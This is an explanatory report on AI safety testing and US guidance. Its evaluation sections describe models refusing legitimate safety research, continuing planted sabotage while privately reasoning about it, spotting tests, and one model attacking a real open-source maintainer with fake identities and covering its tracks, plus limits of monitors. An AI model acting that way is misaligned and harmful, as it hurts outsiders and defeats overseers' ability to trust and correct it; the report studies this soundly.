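For example, the assistant might have to write training examples that would make its own next version less protective of itself. To prevent that, it could write weak examples and submit them as finished work. The team could then repeat the task with a different model as the subject. If the assistant sabotaged the work only when the research was about itself, self-preservation would be a likely motive.

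A second model, the evaluator, played the user. It received a description of the scenario, wrote the user's messages and made up the output of every command the assistant ran. If the assistant refused or said that it was in a test, the evaluator could rewind the conversation and try another approach. One run could therefore contain several versions of the same conversation. Counting only the last version would miss suspicions the assistant expressed in earlier ones, so the team also recorded whether a behaviour occurred in any version and how often it occurred across all of them.

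The evaluator, which the team had instructed to look for misalignment, also sometimes made harmless tasks look suspicious. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to do pupils' homework, which some assistants refused. The team added routine scenarios without that instruction to see how much difference it made.

### Making the scenarios realistic

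In its standard form, Petri often revealed that a scenario was a test. The evaluator might invent a suspiciously convenient tool, produce obviously fake command output or play an implausible user. To make the scenarios more convincing, the UK AISI team imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They intercepted the requests the real product sent to Anthropic and copied its tools and its way of handling long conversations. In the scenarios, the assistant was a version of Claude Code for Anthropic's own staff.

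The team then measured how convincing the simulation was. They took records of UK AISI staff using the real Claude Code for ordinary work, summarised the tasks and ran the same tasks through the simulation. They showed the three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also judged the new set-up less like a test than standard Petri in 74% of comparisons.

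When asked, however, all three models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real work, often because the situations were more sensitive and the stakes higher. More realistic fake command output can't remove that clue, because the clue comes from the task itself. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if a real task of the same kind would make the model equally suspicious. That is plausible for a company that regularly gives its models such work. But if these tasks are common in tests and rare in practice, a model has good reason to treat one as a test.

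### No confirmed sabotage, but many refusals

An AI grader flagged a small share of runs as possible sabotage. Staff read some of these and judged all the ones they read to be false alarms. In most of them, the assistant had done something less than ideal but had given a reasonable justification. The team thought the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario, but could not completely rule out sabotage.

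The team had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grader on, so they could not directly measure how many cases it would miss. They could read the Claude models' private reasoning but not GPT-5's, so they were less likely to spot a plan that GPT-5 left out of its answers.

Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, while Opus 4.1 declined much less often and GPT-5 hardly ever did. Sometimes the models objected to the aim of the research, arguing, for instance, that a model's self-preservation could sometimes be valid or that models should be able to report wrongdoing. In other cases they objected to taking part in their own training, or said that humans should approve such a far-reaching change.

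The purpose of the research had the most effect on how often the assistants refused. They refused about as often overall whether or not the research was about the assistant itself, which counts against self-preservation as the main explanation.

The institute's staff also encountered this behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing the scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. It also declined to alter transcripts for an experiment on evaluation awareness until a researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered. The pre-release version of Opus 4.5 refused even with this explanation.

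A refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because the user can see it and give the job to someone else. It still causes problems if companies depend on AI assistants for safety research. Refusals also weaken the sabotage test, since a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it.

### How often the models suspected a test

Souly and colleagues also searched the transcripts for places where a model suggested, without prompting, that it might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. After such a mention, the model often carried on with the task and later reasoned as if everything were real, so a mention doesn't mean that the model was convinced it was being tested.

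GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is weak evidence that it did not suspect one, because the team could not see its reasoning and it wrote less than the other models while using tools. The figures for the Claude models can also miss suspicions that a model does not write down, so the team also asked models directly. Opus 4.5 mentioned its suspicions less often than Sonnet 4.5 but was at least as good at recognising a test when asked. A model that mentions suspicions less often may therefore not be easier to fool.

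### The April 2026 follow-up

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger set of 297 scenarios, in which the assistant always worked alone. The institute ran them on pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and on two slightly older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It again found no cases of a model starting sabotage on its own. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so they had many more chances to sabotage the work than the models that kept refusing.

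The institute added a new kind of test, in which it used another model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning, and presented this to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could report and fix the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, in 65% of cases the model privately reasoned about sabotage while presenting the work to the user as harmless. The figure was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute did not know why it was so much higher for Mythos Preview.

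It's less clear how this applies to real use. A model would rarely find a half-finished sabotage attempt in its own history, although it could inherit one from another model working on the same project. The institute also left open whether models that continue sabotage are more likely to start it.

### What a clean result supports

The absence of sabotage is strongest as evidence against frequent, unprovoked sabotage in situations like those tested. If a model sabotages each task independently with probability r, the chance that it completes n tasks without sabotage is (1 − r)^n. Over 297 tasks, a model with a 1% sabotage rate would show no sabotage about 5% of the time, and a model with a 0.1% rate about 74% of the time. One run of each scenario could therefore make a 1% rate unlikely but could not rule out a 0.1% rate. The earlier case study gives rates without a total number of runs, so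 readers can't make the same calculation for it.

This calculation assumes that the grader catches every case and that the model behaves as it would in real work, but neither is certain. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a probability p that a model would sabotage safety research in real use. If the test would detect such a model with probability d and never flags a model that wouldn't sabotage research, the probability after a clean result is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). Starting from 10%, a clean result would lower the official's estimate to about 2% if the test detects four in five such models, but only to about 8% if it detects one in five.

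Nobody knows d for these tests. Evaluation awareness probably lowers it, especially for the models the institute would most like to catch. A model that sabotages only when confident of getting away with it might behave perfectly in a scenario it recognises as a test. All four models in the April follow-up could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. The institute called its findings initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, which seems about right. A company could use them as one reason among several to trust an assistant with safety work, but they wouldn't justify removing human review.

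The scenarios also tested only whether a model would work against the task it had been given, not whether it might pursue that task so hard that it harmed other people.

### The July 2026 incident

Three months after the follow-up, Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, did something similar during a UK AISI hacking test. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a comparison of a new simulated network with an existing one, in which staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. The agents had open internet access, and the institute had switched off the developers' hacking filters to see the models' full ability.

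On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They later found that in 10 of the runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

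In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It used several fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. In another case, an agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it left.

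Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone either, because the institute hadn't thought a model with alignment training would need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

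UK AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of the sandbox. It had accepted the risk of giving such access to earlier, less capable models and acknowledged that it had not reconsidered quickly enough.

### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 had referred to the real people as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Agents on long tasks work partly from summaries of what they have already done, so the researchers recreated the summary from just before the attack, added facts to it and let the model continue. Another model simulated the results of its commands, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers gave Mythos 5 the same summary and asked it about the maintainer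 and the limits of its task.

The added facts indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it carried on with the job without being asked, it kept attacking, and with 16 added facts it still attacked in every run. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. A user would normally put such an order in the instructions, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary.

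Testers who relied on a questionnaire about whether the attack was acceptable would have given Mythos 5 a good mark under conditions in which it went on to attack. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

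Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it looked for conclusions that would let it carry on. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. Every invalid argument they found, from any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 were merely bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion.

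The evidence for this explanation is still indirect because it comes largely from what the models wrote in their reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions. The researchers suspected that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

### Testing the behaviour in other models

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the same team built an alignment evaluation from it. They wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a clear target, and began every run with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they read its reasoning to find the main explanation.

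| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
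| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score but mainly gave different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that it would be hard to carry out, so GPT-5.5 might attack if it had an easier route or more skill. These reasons are only indicative, because many transcripts contained several and some were hard to interpret.

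Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5. This may be because their training improved or because they became better at spotting alignment tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement. The institute's researchers say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment when the models' awareness of being tested has also risen so much.

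GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. A model that thinks its environment is fake may attack more readily than it would on the live internet, so 32% could overestimate how often it would attack in real use. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested would tend to attack less, which would lower the figure, and a single percentage can't separate the two effects.

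Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. In July, Mythos 5's output also described its surroundings as simulated, but they were real.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic examined the incident separately, and both it and UK AISI published their findings on 23 October 2026. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The two organisations discussed their findings as they worked, and a few researchers at each could read the full transcripts. UK AISI also agreed to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which matters because UK AISI was investigating its own test and Anthropic its own model.

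By then, Anthropic had dealt with similar cases of its own. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

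Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which happened in January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Misconduct during a test can evidently go unnoticed for months if the people running the test look only at the score.

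### Running such tests safely

In the July test, realism conflicted with safety. UK AISI allowed the model internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters. Both choices made the capability evaluation more informative, but together they allowed the model to act against real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to test increasingly capable agents safely when the incident became public.

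UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its testing. The institute also checked old tests for misconduct it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

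UK AISI argued in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An institute can't assume a model will behave well when the test is meant to find that out. In July, a careful maintainer who had never agreed to take part in the test stopped the malicious code.

Simulated internet services avoid that danger, and the institute used them for all its replays. But they give a model more clues that it is being tested, so the replays lose some of the realism that made the July evidence striking.

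Monitoring also has limits. Many monitors are AI models that read another model's reasoning and actions. If the model being monitored reasons plausibly but wrongly that a target is part of the exercise, the monitor may accept this. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's earlier incident. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

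## How evaluation research becomes government guidance

After the July 2026 incident, UK AISI's staff had lessons that would be useful to other testers, such as the need to tell an agent in writing to leave outsiders alone. In the United States, NIST has the job of turning such lessons into guidance. Since 2024 it has published a series of documents on how to test AI models and manage their risks, often while researchers were still arguing about the methods.

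### How NIST writes guidance

NIST usually starts by finding out what researchers and companies already do. For its report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), staff held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also collected 87 research papers, starting with 23 and adding others from references and workshop participants' suggestions. They sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the papers into themes. A researcher from UK AISI was among the outside reviewers who commented on drafts of the report.

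For most guidance, NIST then releases an "initial public draft" and invites comments, typically for one to three months. Anyone can reply, including companies, trade associations and research groups. NIST revises the text and publishes either a final version or another draft. In November 2026, for example, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which its staff had compiled from published research, conversations with experts and their own work. NIST accepted comments until 18 December.

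The table lists NIST's main documents on evaluation and their status in early December 2026. All of them are voluntary.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse a model | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Initial public draft, January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published February 2026 |
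| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | Published March 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | Initial public draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |
| Key practices for incidents | AI agents that overstep their limits during training or testing | Version 1.0, October 2026 |

NIST keeps a list of the American centre's updates, which isn't complete. It shows no final version of AI 800-1 or AI 800-2.

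### Judging the risk of misuse

AI 800-1 has the broadest scope. The executive order of October 2023 had also required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The US AI Safety Institute released a first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order five days later.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is mainly for companies that build large models from scratch. It sets out seven objectives, from identifying risks before training to disclosing how the company managed them. For each objective, NIST suggests practices, gives advice on carrying them out and lists records that would show whether a company had followed them.

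A developer starts by writing "threat profiles". Each one names who might misuse the model, the steps they would have to complete to cause harm, and which of those steps the model could help with. A criminal gang and a foreign state might both use a model to find flaws in software, but the developer profiles them separately because they would use those flaws differently. The developer then estimates how likely each kind of harm is and how bad it would be. NIST asks for an estimate of the risk that the model adds, so the developer has to consider what the same people could already do with older models and other tools.

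NIST recommends beginning with quick automated tests, then moving to slower, more precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. It advises evaluators to get the best performance they can from a model through prompts, added software or further training. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, NIST says they should account for that when interpreting the score. This advice reflects the problem described earlier, that a low score on a capability evaluation may show only that the tester didn't try hard enough.

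NIST wants the red teams that test safeguards to have relevant expertise and no reason to want the safeguards to hold. It says a red team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. It also says companies should consider waiving their terms of service and legal claims so that testers don't risk being sued for their work.

Some harmful tasks are too dangerous to attempt, so a red team needs a substitute. NIST advises choosing a substitute that is at least as easy as the real task. If the team fails at the substitute, it would probably fail at the real task too. Failing at a harder substitute would be falsely reassuring, because the team might still be able to do the real task.

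NIST also lists reasons why this might not work. Few companies can match the time, money and skills of a determined attacker, and a model's results on one task may not predict its results on another that looks similar. In NIST's view, methods for checking safeguards under realistic conditions were only beginning to appear.

### What changed after public comment

METR, an independent evaluator, commented on at least five US government proposals or requests for advice between June 2023 and March 2025. One was the first draft of NIST's AI 800-1. In September 2024, METR suggested that NIST expand the draft's guidance on elicitation and robust safeguards.

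The second draft covers both subjects in some detail. Besides the advice on elicitation described above, NIST tells developers to gather evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. It suggests testing the model with and without its safeguards, and as part of a finished product. It also asks developers to consider what happens once a way round a safeguard becomes public, and how fast they could fix it.

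The second draft covers subjects on which METR had asked for more guidance, but that doesn't show how much NIST added or prove that METR's comment was the reason. The US institute's own staff had also just dealt with both problems when testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could have reached the same conclusions without METR.

Other groups have described changes between the drafts. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, welcomed more detail on timing and expanded guidance for companies other than the original developer, such as cloud providers. It said several changes matched its earlier feedback. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that supports open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Both groups had an interest in showing that their comments mattered, and many others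 may have wanted the same changes.

NIST seems to have only partly met some requests. In its response to the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed reorganising the seven objectives to follow a model's life from the first risk assessment to the analysis of incidents. The second draft includes a diagram that matches the objectives to stages of a model's life, though NIST notes that three of the objectives may apply at every stage.

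SIIA, a software industry trade association, wanted NIST to admit how little anyone could yet measure, and proposed labelling practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. In a footnote to the second draft, NIST conceded that current science might not allow developers to fully achieve some of the objectives. In those cases, following the advice might only bring them closer to the objectives.

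In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, noted the need for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, which the first draft did not cover. The second draft still covered only deliberate misuse. For two years after MIRI's comment, the main NIST drafts on testing focused much more on what people might do with a model than on what it might do by itself.

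### Running and reporting benchmark tests

AI 800-2 covers one kind of evaluation, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and marks the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft draws on measurement research and CAISI's experience testing advanced models with American companies. It is mainly for technical staff at AI developers, businesses that use AI, and outside evaluators.

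NIST divides evaluation into three stages. Evaluators first decide what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that suit that purpose. They then set up and run the tests, and finally analyse and report the results.

The first stage is easy to get wrong. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, gives the example of a benchmark that measures how often a model answers maths problems correctly. Its developer may claim that the model is good at mathematical reasoning, but that claim needs further support because the model could have memorised similar problems. Metrologists, who study measurement, call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

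Keller and colleagues also describe weaknesses in how people report results. Some reports leave out error bars, and many give no human score for comparison, so a reader can't tell whether an AI diagnostic tool that is right 80% of the time is better or worse than a doctor. Others leave out details needed to judge whether the test was sound.

NIST asked commenters which practices in AI 800-2 were established, which were emerging, and when evaluations other than benchmarks would be more useful. Benchmarks suit organisations that are short of time, money or expertise, but they can't be used to answer every question about a model.

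The International Network was also working on automated tests. On 13 February 2026, two weeks after NIST released the AI 800-2 draft, the Network published agreed practices and open questions from the San Diego meeting, which people from industry and technical organisations also attended. NIST described the consensus as preliminary and cited the draft as an example of the American work that the consensus reflected.

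Finding the same advice in both documents isn't independent confirmation, because the Americans helped to write both. NIST also says that it uses the Network to promote US interests as well as better measurement. Agreement among the ten members is still useful, because if they run automated tests in similar ways, one institute can make more use of another's results.

### What a benchmark score measures

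AI testers often treat benchmark questions as a sample from which to judge how well a model performs in general, just as a teacher usually uses a 20-word spelling test to judge how well pupils spell. But testers don't always make this clear when they report a score.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty is different.

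Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, five times each. The model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%.

For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from luck in the attempts. If the model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, one attempt has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of five attempts has a fifth of that:

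- Easier questions: 0.9 × 0.1 / 5 = 0.018
- Harder questions: 0.5 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.050

The average of these is 0.034. The overall score is an average over 100 questions, so its variance is 0.034 / 100 = 0.00034. The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. It measures how far the score would typically vary if the tester repeated the test.

For generalized accuracy, the tester also has to allow for luck in the choice of questions, since another 100 might have included more hard ones. The model's chance of success on each question is 0.2 above or below the average of 0.7, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance for each question. The total variance per question is 0.034 + 0.04 = 0.074. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.027, or 2.7 points.

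A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. The tester could report roughly 66% to 74% for these 100 questions, and a wider 65% to 75% for questions of this kind in general.

The distinction also affects how a tester should use a limited budget. Running the same 100 questions more times would eventually reduce the first standard error almost to zero, but the second could never fall below √(0.04 / 100), or 2 points, because there would still be only 100 questions. If the tester instead used the 500 attempts on 500 different questions, the second standard error would already be about 2 points, or √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500).

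A common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy, but it is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also found that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A company might therefore be right that its model beat a rival's on a particular benchmark, but still lack good evidence that it would win on a new set of similar questions.

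NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a technique that is well established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, for one AI model, it is:

logit(p_i) = b + u_i, with u_i normally distributed around zero

Here p_i is the chance of a correct answer to question i. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. The constant b describes how well the AI model does on a question of average difficulty. The term u_i is positive for easier questions and negative for harder ones. In the statistical model, these values follow a bell curve.

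In the example above, a 90% chance means odds of nine to one, and ln 9 is about 2.2. A 50% chance means even odds, and ln 1 is 0. So b is about 1.1, halfway between the two logarithms, and u_i is +1.1 for the easier questions and −1.1 for the harder ones. Converting b back to a probability gives 75%, the chance of success on a question of average difficulty. Generalized accuracy is still 70%, because it is the average chance of success across all the questions.

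Mixed models can give a narrower margin of error from the same data when their assumptions fit. Those assumptions don't fit the example, because its questions fall into two groups instead of following a bell curve. NIST acknowledges that mixed models depend on more assumptions than simple averages do, but notes that testers can check some of them and may find problems with a benchmark in the process.

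NIST tried the method on the results of 22 language models on three public benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was harder for the models than physics or biology. The question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged how hard their questions were.

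The method can also reveal differences behind equal scores. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables of data and questions about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, scores varied more from question to question, but a model's repeated answers to the same question were more consistent. On the logic problems, a model was more likely to get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A business could learn not to use a model for tasks it always fails, but unpredictable errors would be harder to plan for.

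These margins of error don't account for a badly chosen benchmark. If the questions aren't typical of the work a model will do, or the answers were in its training data, a tester can calculate the uncertainty correctly and still mislead the reader.

### Comparing people with and without AI

Even a perfect benchmark score wouldn't show how much a model helps a person. Keller and colleagues listed as an open question how to measure whether AI improves people's ability to do physical tasks, such as realistic laboratory biology. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced draft recommended practices for studies that measure this.

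Uplift studies are expensive to do well because people vary so much. Suppose 50 volunteers attempt a task with an AI model and 50 without it, and 40% of the first group succeed compared with 20% of the second. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 37.5 points, so the model might make almost no difference or nearly triple the success rate. Narrowing that range would take hundreds more volunteers, and the developer might replace the model before they finished.

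Shared practices can't remove that cost, but they could help research teams design studies that are similar enough to combine. Officials could then learn more from several small studies together than from any one of them.

### Monitoring after release

AI 800-4 gives evaluators few instructions. It is mainly a record of what they don't yet know how to do. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds, each with its own question:

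- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operations:** does the service remain reliable?
- **Human factors:** are its outputs clear and useful to people?
- **Security:** can someone attack or misuse it?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it benefit people more widely?

One argument for continuing to test after release is that controlled tests can't reproduce all the ways people use a product. Evaluation awareness is also cited as a reason not to rely only on tests before release.

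Workshop participants complained that they often didn't know what to monitor, or what to do when they found something odd. One didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Human factors came up proportionally more in the workshop than in the research papers, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the human side of monitoring.

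Some of the evidence comes from alignment research. In one exercise, several teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. Outside monitors may therefore need access to much more than a model's answers. Rao and colleagues also cite early successes in monitoring models' written reasoning, but warn that the method needs more research. UK AISI found in December 2026 that such monitoring is getting harder, which suggests the warning was justified.

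Better monitoring can also conflict with privacy. The records that would help an investigator trace a harmful event may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without users' consent.

### Incidents during training and testing

In October 2026 NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance on models that act against their operators' wishes. It wrote the document with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. The guidance is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

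The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions doesn't meet the definition, because it is following instructions. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. The agencies also define near-misses, in which an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen.

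Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project seems to meet this definition, which covers implicit limits. UK AISI had not told the model to leave outsiders alone, but it had set a hacking challenge with a clear target, and deceiving a stranger was not part of the challenge. A tester therefore can't dismiss such behaviour just because no written rule forbade it.

The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Much of the advice on preparation addresses problems that UK AISI and Anthropic had just experienced:

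- **Instructions.** Testers should tell agents what the task covers and what is off limits.
- **Internet access.** Agents should reach only approved addresses where possible, through a gateway that somebody monitors.
- **Contact between agents.** Testers should use fresh infrastructure for each run where they can, and restrict agents to the intended channels. In July, agents had reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind.
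- **Mistakes in the set-up.** Testers should expect agents to find and exploit errors often. One such mistake had given Anthropic's models internet access.

UK AISI's replays suggest that the instructions alone will not be enough, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when told not to. Restrictions on internet access depend less on the model's cooperation, although a capable agent may get around those too.

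For later stages, the agencies recommend checking that the monitors work, keeping evidence and shutting down unwanted activity. Operators should confirm that they can contain the agents before restarting them, then inform the people affected, the government and the public. The agencies deferred some matters, including a scale for incident severity.

NIST had begun work on this subject before the summer's incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation at a NIST workshop on 14 May, traced this work to the AI Action Plan, which called for including AI in the country's existing plans for responding to cyberattacks. More than 400 people took part in the workshop. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), they discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST published its report on the workshop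 on 2 November, after the key practices had come out. It now plans to update its general guidelines on responding to security incidents.

The key practices provide some of the guidance on accidents and misalignment that MIRI had wanted. They help an organisation limit the damage when an agent misbehaves. Alignment evaluations address the separate problem of finding out beforehand whether a model is inclined to misbehave, but they are still at an early stage.

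### Guidance on an unsettled science

Official advice on an immature science could make weak methods permanent. Even when the advice is voluntary, companies may adopt a method because a government agency recommends it, train their staff to use it and keep it after researchers have found something better. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. NIST also intends AI 800-2 to inform purchasing decisions, so a company that wants government contracts might feel it has little choice but to follow AI 800-2.

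A reasonable testing method can quickly become outdated. After the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, a guideline could sensibly have capped runs at 100 messages. By 2026, a tester who followed it would have badly underestimated the best models, whose performance kept improving over much longer runs.

NIST doesn't dispute that the science is immature. Keller and colleagues write that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Rao and colleagues quote other researchers' warning that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year".

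NIST keeps its advice flexible. In AI 800-1, it accepts that other practices may achieve the same objectives and expects people to develop new ones. A company that chooses an alternative can record why it works at least as well. NIST also tells evaluators to update their tests as the science improves, and it calls the practices in AI 800-2 "preliminary". NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to change the details of their advice on incidents.

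Waiting for the science to settle would also have a drawback. Participants in NIST's monitoring workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance, and companies will keep testing models whether or not they get it. Without guidance, many would probably continue to publish scores with no margin of error or human comparison.

NIST's answer works better for some kinds of advice than others. The arithmetic in AI 800-3 will remain correct however good models become, and testers will always need to explain what a score is meant to measure. Advice about particular tasks, computing budgets or security controls will go out of date much faster, so it is safe only if NIST keeps revising it. NIST has been slow to do this with AI 800-1. Leaving it as a draft has kept NIST from making its methods permanent, but companies looking for the agency's advice on misuse will still find a second draft from January 2025,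 which predates the agents that broke into real systems in 2026.

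## How guidance becomes a formal standard or a legal duty

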